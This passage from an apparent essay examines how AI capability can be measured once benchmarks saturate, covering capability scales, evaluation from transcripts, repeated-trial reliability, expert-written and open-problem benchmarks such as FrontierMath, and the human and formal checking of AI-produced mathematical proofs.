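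*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection to any claim that progress has doubled in speed. It argues that such a claim needs a scale with equal units, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has them. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The units in item response theory seem equal because each one multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to the chance of success. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, bend the curves to match, and predict every score exactly as well. This would change the rate of progress without changing the ranking of models.

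### Scales based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues, who compared measures of intelligence with early temperature scales, define an item's level by the fraction of people in the world who could solve it. If that fraction is p, the level is −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can solve an item at level 1, and one in a thousand can solve an item at level 3.

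Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate what fraction of people would answer each item correctly. They start with items that people have already attempted, from sources such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model each item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. The model then estimates the rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. The researchers check such estimates by predicting a larger group's results from a smaller group's. They also adjust the base separately for each of 18 dimensions, such as reasoning and knowledge, so that a given level is equally rare in each. They also conclude that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

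This method improves on comparing a system with a few graduate students, but it doesn't reach far above human level. With about eight billion people and a base of 10, an item that only one living person can solve is at about level 9.9. If nobody can solve an item, p is zero and the formula gives no level. The method also has written descriptions of how demanding an item is, which could in principle continue past that point, but at present they stop at "5+". The evidence for the size of each step comes largely from questions written for schoolchildren.

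### Looking at how a system solved an easy item

A score records only whether each response was right. The full transcript also contains the steps, the dead ends and any use of tools. In chess, a strong player can often tell a master from a good amateur even when both win. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* asks whether transcripts can similarly distinguish AI systems that both answer correctly.

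*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) recreated saturation with past models so that its predictions could be checked. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. An item counted as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group all answered it correctly. The prediction methods saw only correct responses to saturated items, so they couldn't use correctness to tell models apart. The study estimated the models' true abilities from the remaining, harder items, using item response theory.

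The researchers tried four methods on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. One method used simple features such as the length of the response, another used a numerical summary of the text, and a third had a language model score each transcript separately. In the fourth, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. As a baseline, they guessed that every new model was as able as the average earlier one.

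Pairwise comparison did much better than the other methods, with a mean squared error of 0.26 against 1.37 for the baseline. Its typical error was therefore about half a unit of ability instead of 1.2. No other method clearly beat the baseline overall. The advantage was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the error in coding and more than tripled it in cybersecurity and science. This matters because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise comparison beat the baseline on all six private models in a coding trial, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its error didn't grow when new models were further ahead of the old ones.

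The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. In mathematics, it underestimated all five of these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text cut the squared error by only about half, so its unfamiliar style explained only part of the error.

That is the worst kind of error for safety. An evaluator who needs an upper bound on a system's ability can tolerate an estimate that is too high, but this one was much too low, just when ability had jumped. The mistake could be discovered because harder items with known answers existed. When people can no longer write harder items, a similar mistake could go unnoticed. For now, the method is a promising way to keep a test useful for a few more months, and perhaps to detect differences between two systems with perfect scores.

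### Easy items and reliability

Another reply is that the tests can still measure improvement if examiners require a higher success rate. Marcus makes this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responding to the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. The headline figures are based on only a 50% success rate. Marcus argues that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%, and that reliability has always been the main weakness of this kind of AI.

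METR publishes time horizons at an 80% success rate, which are much shorter than its 50% horizons. It doesn't publish them at 99%, because that would take many more tasks and the results would be very sensitive to broken ones. As the table above shows, if 5% of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect system never reaches 99%, and the examiner would conclude that it is unreliable at every task length.

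A reliability test can avoid some of this by using questions so simple that people can be sure of the answers. Suppose a model answers 97% of these questions correctly on a single try, and the examiner then gives credit only for questions it answers correctly on all five tries. If the model fails the same few questions every time, its score stays at 97%. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, its score falls to about 86%. A large drop would therefore mean that many of the failures are scattered over questions the model usually gets right.

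Repetition can also separate systems on the old 200-item test. With a correct answer key, systems with abilities 6 and 8 score 98.2% and 99.8% on one try. Under the five-out-of-five rule, the scores become 91% and 99% if the tries are independent. The gap looks much larger, but the extra evidence comes from having 1,000 results instead of 200, and averaging them would separate the two systems about as well. In practice, repeated tries add less evidence, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of the medium-length tasks in METR's collection.

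Easy items can therefore still distinguish systems long after single-try scores on them have saturated, and for many purposes they measure the right thing. A company that wants software to handle thousands of routine payments cares more about the failure rate than about the hardest problem the software can solve. But for some achievements the hardest problem matters more. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. The hardest problem also matters more for some dangerous abilities, because a person trying to misuse a model can ask a hundred times and keep the best result, and the model's record on easy questions gives no upper bound on how good that result might be.

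## Who can write a task that no human can solve

Finding the hardest problem a system can solve requires someone to pose problems at the edge of its ability. Half of premise 4 is that people cannot reliably write items harder than the ones they can solve. This fits most people's experience of exams, where the teacher could get full marks on the paper they set, although the teacher wrote it with books and no time limit, on topics they already understood. People can also pose some very hard problems without any idea how to solve them.

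### Authors who know the answer

One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist who studies hummingbirds can write this question in a few minutes, and almost nobody else can answer it. The exam has 2,500 hard questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The anatomist would probably fail the questions on abstract algebra and the one on the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. No single person could do well on the whole exam, even though each question's author can answer it.

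The organisers also tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review. Each question needed a short, checkable answer and a written solution. A prize fund of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

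The first published scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design. A test made of questions that current models fail will start near zero whether or not the questions are hard for people, so we can learn little from those scores about how far the models were from human experts. The later rise is more informative. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and AI Stats' page for the exam lists Claude Fable 5 at 64.5% in June 2026, using tools.

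Humanity's Last Exam is difficult largely because of its breadth, whereas FrontierMath is difficult because of its depth. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), experts wrote 350 original problems for it, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the harder Tier 4. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. An author can write such a problem without being much cleverer than the people who will attempt it. Someone who has spent a year on a research question can ask for a number that follows from the result, and a colleague starting from scratch has to redo much of that work to find it.

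When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the two best of six models solved 2% of its problems, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that, in the near term, anyone who wasn't a real expert in the area would need something like a graduate student in a related field, a modern AI and a lot of algebra software to solve them. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. An earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of that year, according to the same article. The newer figures come from a second version of the test, for which Epoch AI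 corrected 135 problems and removed twelve (Digital Applied, 2026). Those changes raised every model's scores, but they affected fewer than half of the problems and cannot account for the whole rise.

A group of authors given time can therefore write a test that no individual could solve, but the test is still limited to what people have collectively worked out already. The best models are now close to that limit on FrontierMath.

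### Is the supply of experts the limit?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage of people who can write hard items is what limits AI measurement. They start from the familiar point that an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and write this as

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

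where φ is a curve that peaks at zero, and exposure is the degree to which models or their developers have got to know the item. As capability rises, the easier items stop contributing, and somebody has to replace them with harder ones.

Esposito and Zhang think that very few professionals can write such tasks. A good task writer needs deep knowledge of the field, judgement in cases that no rule covers, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. They call people with all four the "evaluative 1%". Ten thousand less expert writers cannot replace a hundred of them, because the less expert writers would mostly produce more items of easy or medium difficulty. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of keeping a benchmark useful rises faster and faster as AI improves. They also expect private organisations to spend too little on it, since most of the benefit of a good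 public test goes to others.

The evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

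These figures are good evidence that expert judgement is scarce, but they don't show that its cost accelerates. The accelerating cost is an assumption of the model, and the pay data only compare harder and easier tasks on one platform. They don't track the cost of a useful benchmark item as AI improves. The model also makes an item's difficulty depend on the quality of the person who writes it, which is close to assuming premise 4. This assumption seems reasonable for an atypical medical diagnosis or a legal question without precedent, where writing a good item takes much the same skill as answering it. It is wrong for some tasks that almost anyone can make as hard as they like.

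### Choosing the answer first

Multiplying the prime numbers 641 and 877 by hand takes a minute and gives 562,157. Somebody who has only the product can look for the two primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. They will succeed on the 116th attempt, and can check their answer with one multiplication.

A person can write a factoring puzzle without factoring anything, by choosing two primes and multiplying them. The primes are a planted answer, meaning one that is chosen first and has the task built around it. Multiplying two six-digit primes takes little work, but finding them from their product by trying one divisor after another could take tens of thousands of divisions. Faster methods exist, but even the best published ones need an enormous amount of computing for a number with hundreds of digits.

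In 1991, RSA Laboratories, a security company's research arm, began publishing large numbers as a public challenge to factor them. The numbers are named after the RSA encryption system, whose security depends on factoring being hard. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number on the list, using computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. The list also includes an 896-bit number. Setting this larger number takes hardly any extra work, but factoring it takes roughly seven times as much computing, by the usual formula for the fastest published method.

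The same trick works elsewhere in mathematics. Differentiating x·sin(x²) is a school exercise and gives sin(x²) + 2x²·cos(x²). Integrating that result is harder, because neither term has an integral that can be written with ordinary functions, although their sum does. An author can start from the answer in this way whenever the question is easy to derive from the answer but the reverse is hard. The method can't produce a task whose answer is a cure for an untreatable disease, because the author would have to know the cure first.

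Test authors can also have a program write the tasks. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025), or NPPC, generates puzzles from 25 NP-complete problems. A computer can check a solution to these problems quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. In a typical puzzle, the solver must choose numbers from a list of fifty that add up to a given total. Checking an answer takes a single sum, but there are more than a million billion possible choices. The program can generate endless new puzzles, so a model is less likely to have memorised them, and it can make them harder by adding more numbers.

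At the most extreme settings, every model tested in the NPPC paper scored below 10%. The strongest were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini, all long since overtaken. The paper calls the benchmark "uncrushable", and unless a fast general method for solving its problems is found, there will always be a setting that defeats every system. But a setting that every system fails can't show which is better, so the useful settings are near the strongest system's limit and have to change as systems improve. It is also hard to tell which abilities determine that limit. The models' failures included arithmetic slips and circular reasoning, which suggests that the scores depended partly on sustaining long calculations. A model allowed to write and run code could use a standard puzzle-solving program for most of the work.

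### Secrets, luck and computing power

A task's author can also get the answer from a measurement. CASP, a competition that began in 1994, gives teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The teams predict the shapes, and the organisers compare the predictions with the measurements, so the organisers don't need to be able to predict a shape themselves. Forecasting works the same way. Anyone can ask how high a river will be next Friday, then read the answer from a gauge on the day. In Manheim's example of a cancer scan, a patient's later diagnosis shows that the system was right.

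The outcomes of many such questions depend partly on chance. If an event has a 70% probability, the best possible forecaster will give it 70%, but such events still fail to happen three times in ten. It therefore takes many questions to tell a very good forecaster from a slightly better one. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because nobody knows in advance how predictable the events are.

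Han and colleagues, who proposed the contest in which models set questions for one another, have a more general objection to hidden answers. A model could ask its opponent to guess a number it has secretly chosen, or it could multiply two secret primes and ask for the factors. Mathematicians call the second a trapdoor puzzle because it is easy to solve only for someone who knows the secret. Either question would defeat an excellent opponent, but only because the questioner had private information or the opponent lacked computing power, and neither has much to do with reasoning.

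This is a serious problem for their contest, where the player who holds the secret collects the points. It is less serious for a benchmark written by people, because every system gets the same number to factor and none is given its factors. The factors 641 and 877 can also be worked out from 562,157 alone, whereas a number that someone is thinking of can't be deduced from the question.

The point about computing power is harder to answer, and the factoring of RSA-250 supports it. The team did impressive engineering, but it used the number field sieve, a method that was already about 30 years old, and ran it with open-source software called CADO-NFS. One remedy is to limit computing time. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems allows tasks such as factoring numbers above a certain size within a time limit, where experts believe this is impossible without a general mathematical breakthrough.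 Success would then be strong evidence of a new idea. Until somebody has that idea, though, every system will fail the item, so it can't show which systems are better.

### Problems that nobody has solved

In 1931 Paul Erdős, then 18, asked how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if every way of choosing numbers from the set gives a different total. Doubling each time, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, and mathematicians had found sets where it is only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never be below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question stayed open for 95 years, until a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

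People can pose problems they cannot solve. Open problems are the clearest example, because the people who pose them have no hidden knowledge of the answer. The practical difficulty is grading the responses. Epoch AI handles this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark from FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, by including only problems whose solutions a program can check.

One of them asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Searching through the possible grids is hopeless, because there are 2 to the power of 446,224 of them.

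Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires at minimum that a problem was posed at least ten years ago and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. There are three higher grades of importance, the top one for results that would be candidates for the best of the year in all of mathematics. For the first 14 problems, released in January 2026, the contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, the guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years of full-time work, but the mathematicians thought they might be no better than noise.

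By the end of July the collection had grown to 50 problems, of which AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited the result to three people and Claude. That month a team solved another problem, which asked for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. One member said the human reasoning probably could not be separated from the AI's. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several.

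For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, aiming for those whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra reached a total of five, including the 1931 question, at a cost of more than $220,000. By the end of October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026).

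*UQ* (2025) applies the idea to unsolved questions from websites. An AI judge first works out at least a partial solution of its own, then compares the response with it. The judge must reject partial answers and responses that merely describe the question as an open problem. Nobody has to write a checking program for each question, so the questions can cover more subjects, but the judge has to handle problems that no person has solved. A question may also be unanswered only because few people saw it or because the person who asked it left out something essential.

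### The price of using open problems

A test of 50 or 68 problems is short when most attempts fail. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, first and last place differed by two problems. If all five models had been equally able, two solutions would both have come from the same model about one time in five. Repeated attempts provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts, while the other four models each tried it once and failed.

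No one knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it. Erdős's 1931 question had gone unanswered for most of a century, and GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. Opinions of a problem can also change once a machine has solved it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague had published in 2019 and tried several times to prove without success. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. In July Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it had decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. The decision may have been right, but a benchmark will understate progress if its owners tend to reconsider only the problems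 that AI has solved.

Some of the problems may have no solution. A program can confirm that a grid or a polynomial has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists, and some objects may be too large to check. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its open problems are unsolvable in the required form. A perfect system would then solve between 30 and 45 of 50 problems, and nobody could tell from its score that it was perfect. *FrontierMath Erdős* largely avoids this because it accepts a disproof as a solution, and GPT-6 Astra settled the 1931 question with a disproof.

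Researchers can guarantee that a solution exists by using problems they have just solved but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof that does this. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, so such problems may already be too easy.

Each open problem also works as a test only once. After somebody publishes a solution, later models can look it up or learn it in training, so Epoch AI retires the problem and gives no percentage score for individual systems. The collection can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but not whether next year's model is better than this year's, because the two will be tested on different lists of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this temporarily, since its models work without internet access and those tested by late October had learned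 from text that predates all the solutions. For later models, the researchers can drop the solved conjectures and compare all the models on the rest, although this shortens an already short list.

Replacing the retired problems takes expert labour, so Esposito and Zhang have a point here. Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and their checking programs take so much work. It sells access to the programs to help cover this cost, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer.

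AI companies can also choose their own open problems, but then outsiders may see only the successes. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 that it had given them. It didn't publish which problems the agents had failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The success rate of about 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the other 3,600 were. If an independent group fixes the list in advance, as Epoch AI does, outsiders can see the failures too.

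Many mathematicians object to AI companies using open problems to test their models. The month before OpenAI's announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter warning that the practice could close off lines of research too early, without producing the new techniques, questions and understanding that mathematicians hope to gain along the way. More than 8,000 of their colleagues have signed the letter.

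## Who can check an answer that no human could have found

An open problem counts as solved only once someone has shown that a proposed solution is right. Some tasks, such as factoring, have a verification asymmetry, meaning that their solutions are much easier to check than to find. These tasks are the exceptions to premise 4.

How much easier an answer is to check than to find depends on the task. For some tasks, a little arithmetic or a short program settles whether an answer is right. For others, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) can check the answer, as long as people make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Many answers still need experts to read them, which can take months. For some tasks, nobody can check the answer, at least not by the time they need it. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 includes examples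 of all but the last.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one set of coordinates into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

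Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two coordinates take only slightly longer to work out. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

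To accept the result, people had to understand derivatives and determinants, which students learn in their first year or two of university, but they didn't need to know how the map was found or why it works. *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short Mathematica code for the check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

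The map was much harder to find than to check. By Tao's count, 1,299 equations have to hold at once for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians were certain of the result well before they worked out a geometric explanation for it, and Tao still has no fully satisfactory account of one step.

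The check was this easy because one example is enough to refute a claim about all maps. If the conjecture had been true, Claude would have needed a proof that covered infinitely many maps, and somebody would have had to check that proof.

### What a proof assistant leaves to people

*FrontierMath Erdős* states its conjectures in Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the recent AI results. Lean can check a proof within hours, even one too long for any human to read.

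In November 2026 OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed this check, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that month. The conjecture concerns flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. It held that any two corners can be joined by a path along the edges whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. A mathematician who trusts Lean can accept the disproof without reading the argument, but still has to read the definitions of the shape, the path and the limit on its length. These are elementary, so reading them takes little work.

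Somebody must still do it, because a proof assistant checks whatever theorem a person or an AI system has entered. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that someone enters it in Lean like this:

For every even natural number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0.

On paper, this is the same claim. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and by convention a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. For n = 100 we can choose p = q = 101, because 100 − 101 gives 0 and subtracting 101 again still gives 0. For every n, some large enough prime works in the same way, so a few lines of Lean prove the statement. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Writing n = p + q instead would have avoided the problem.

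A theorem can also mistakenly include an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes it true whatever it concludes. For example, it is true that every prime divisible by 4 is a perfect square, because no prime is divisible by 4.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the paper published with it may be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a Lean proof. Both show that, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. Before accepting this as a solution to the prize problem, people had to compare the theorem with the official wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether that wording allows an outside force. OpenAI says the result establishes two of the statements in the official text,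 and Charles Fefferman, who wrote that text, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

The following month, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. In one estimate, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and proves this weaker result by a different argument. To show how such differences can arise, they asked ChatGPT to write a faulty proof in Lean. The proof argued that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

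According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They also prove that no general procedure can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular statement.

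The mismatch doesn't matter for a benchmark that tests only whether a system has proved a stated theorem, but it does matter to anyone who grades the written proof or wants to use one of its intermediate results. A release may also include Lean code for only part of its claimed results. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October results, lists some with no Lean proof, one with only its lemmas formalised, and another (about how many electrons an atom can hold) with only companion results formalised.

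Mathematicians already treat a formal proof as a reason to believe a result they haven't studied. When OpenAI's models settled one of Henry Yuen's favourite problems in quantum computing, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean version, and expected to need some time to digest it (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). Trusting a proof this way is reasonable if somebody has read the formal statement. Benchmark makers can meet this condition by writing the statement themselves and having others review it before any system attempts the problem.

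### Five physicists and a million lines of code

Even reading the statement can be hard. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. One Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence but not of the mass gap. It consisted of about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

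A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on November 10, although they said they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They had spent their time on the definitions. In an early statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statement agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal and written versions matched.

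In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. Finding the problem took people who knew what a Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be. Lean could not have revealed it, since the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid.

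Some physicists and mathematicians may still disagree about whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit quotes a passage from the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, that excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Arthur Jaffe was on the committee that accepted the proof, and Edward Witten called it a "very important milestone", which suggests that neither shares Woit's low opinion of it. But the objection concerns what the prize description demands, so checking the Lean code can't answer it. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, Woit complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments mostly just compared the Lean code with the written claims, though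 that comparison is the part of the checking that a computer can't finish alone.

An earlier attempt shows that a file can pass the checker and still prove little. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of code as a proof of the entire Yang–Mills problem, including the mass gap, which researchers still consider an open question. The final theorem asserts that some field satisfies a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym", so the theorem's value depends on how the file defines that condition.

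How much people have to understand therefore depends almost entirely on the statement, not the proof. People may need to read only a page for a very long proof about corners and edges, but specialists might have to agree on what a quantum field theory is before even a short proof about quantum fields could be checked.

### When somebody has to read the proof

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Unlike the Jacobian conjecture, this belief couldn't be disproved by a single example, because it is about how fast the number of pairs grows as points are added. The model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that they do better than the grid-based ones.

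Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and OpenAI says they also wrote a companion paper to explain it. They had to follow the whole argument, unlike the Yang–Mills committee. The proof relies on an idea that people could understand once they had seen it. The mathematician Will Sawin explained to readers of the companion material that an obvious approach, keeping one number system and changing the scale, only leads back to Erdős's old result. According to The Decoder, the model instead kept the scale fixed within each number system and moved to ever richer systems. Sawin wrote that it wasn't obvious to any human why this would work. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

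First Proof was designed to test this kind of written proof, using problems that mathematicians have just solved but not published. For the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and kept their proofs, each only about five pages long, encrypted for about a week. There was no official grading, so AI developers had to find experts to assess their attempts, and the wider mathematical community joined in. OpenAI first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after outside mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind had specialists assess the proofs from its Aletheia system. A majority judged six correct, but the specialists disagreed about one of the six.

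These were short proofs of results that somebody had already proved, which is close to the best case for a human grader. The grader knows from the existing proof that the statement is true, but an AI system may take a quite different approach, and its argument can contain a gap even when its conclusion is right.

The volume of work is growing too. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the manuscripts on OpenAI's 372 problems run to more than 700 pages, and that further results followed a few weeks later and needed their own groups of experts. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting that October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people can barely read.

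AI systems can help people check proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof-checking system called OSVerify, which examined eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The experts had a much easier job than the reviewers because OSVerify had already identified where each proof went wrong.

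Approval from an AI checker is much weaker evidence. The same notes describe a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro fixed the error, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

### Wrong keys collect among the hardest items

Answer keys come from the same sort of human checking, usually with less time and money. As systems improve, mistakes in these keys account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong keys, and no system's responses match those wrong keys. A system that solves half of the 950 sound items fails 475 of them plus the 50 faulty ones, so about 10% of its failures come from wrong keys. A system that solves 98% of the sound items fails only 19 of them plus the same 50 faulty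 ones, so about 72% of its failures come from wrong keys.

The stronger system makes far fewer mistakes of its own, so the same number of wrong answer keys now accounts for most of its recorded failures. Anyone who tries to learn what AI still can't do by studying only the items that leading models fail will therefore be looking mostly at mistakes in the test.

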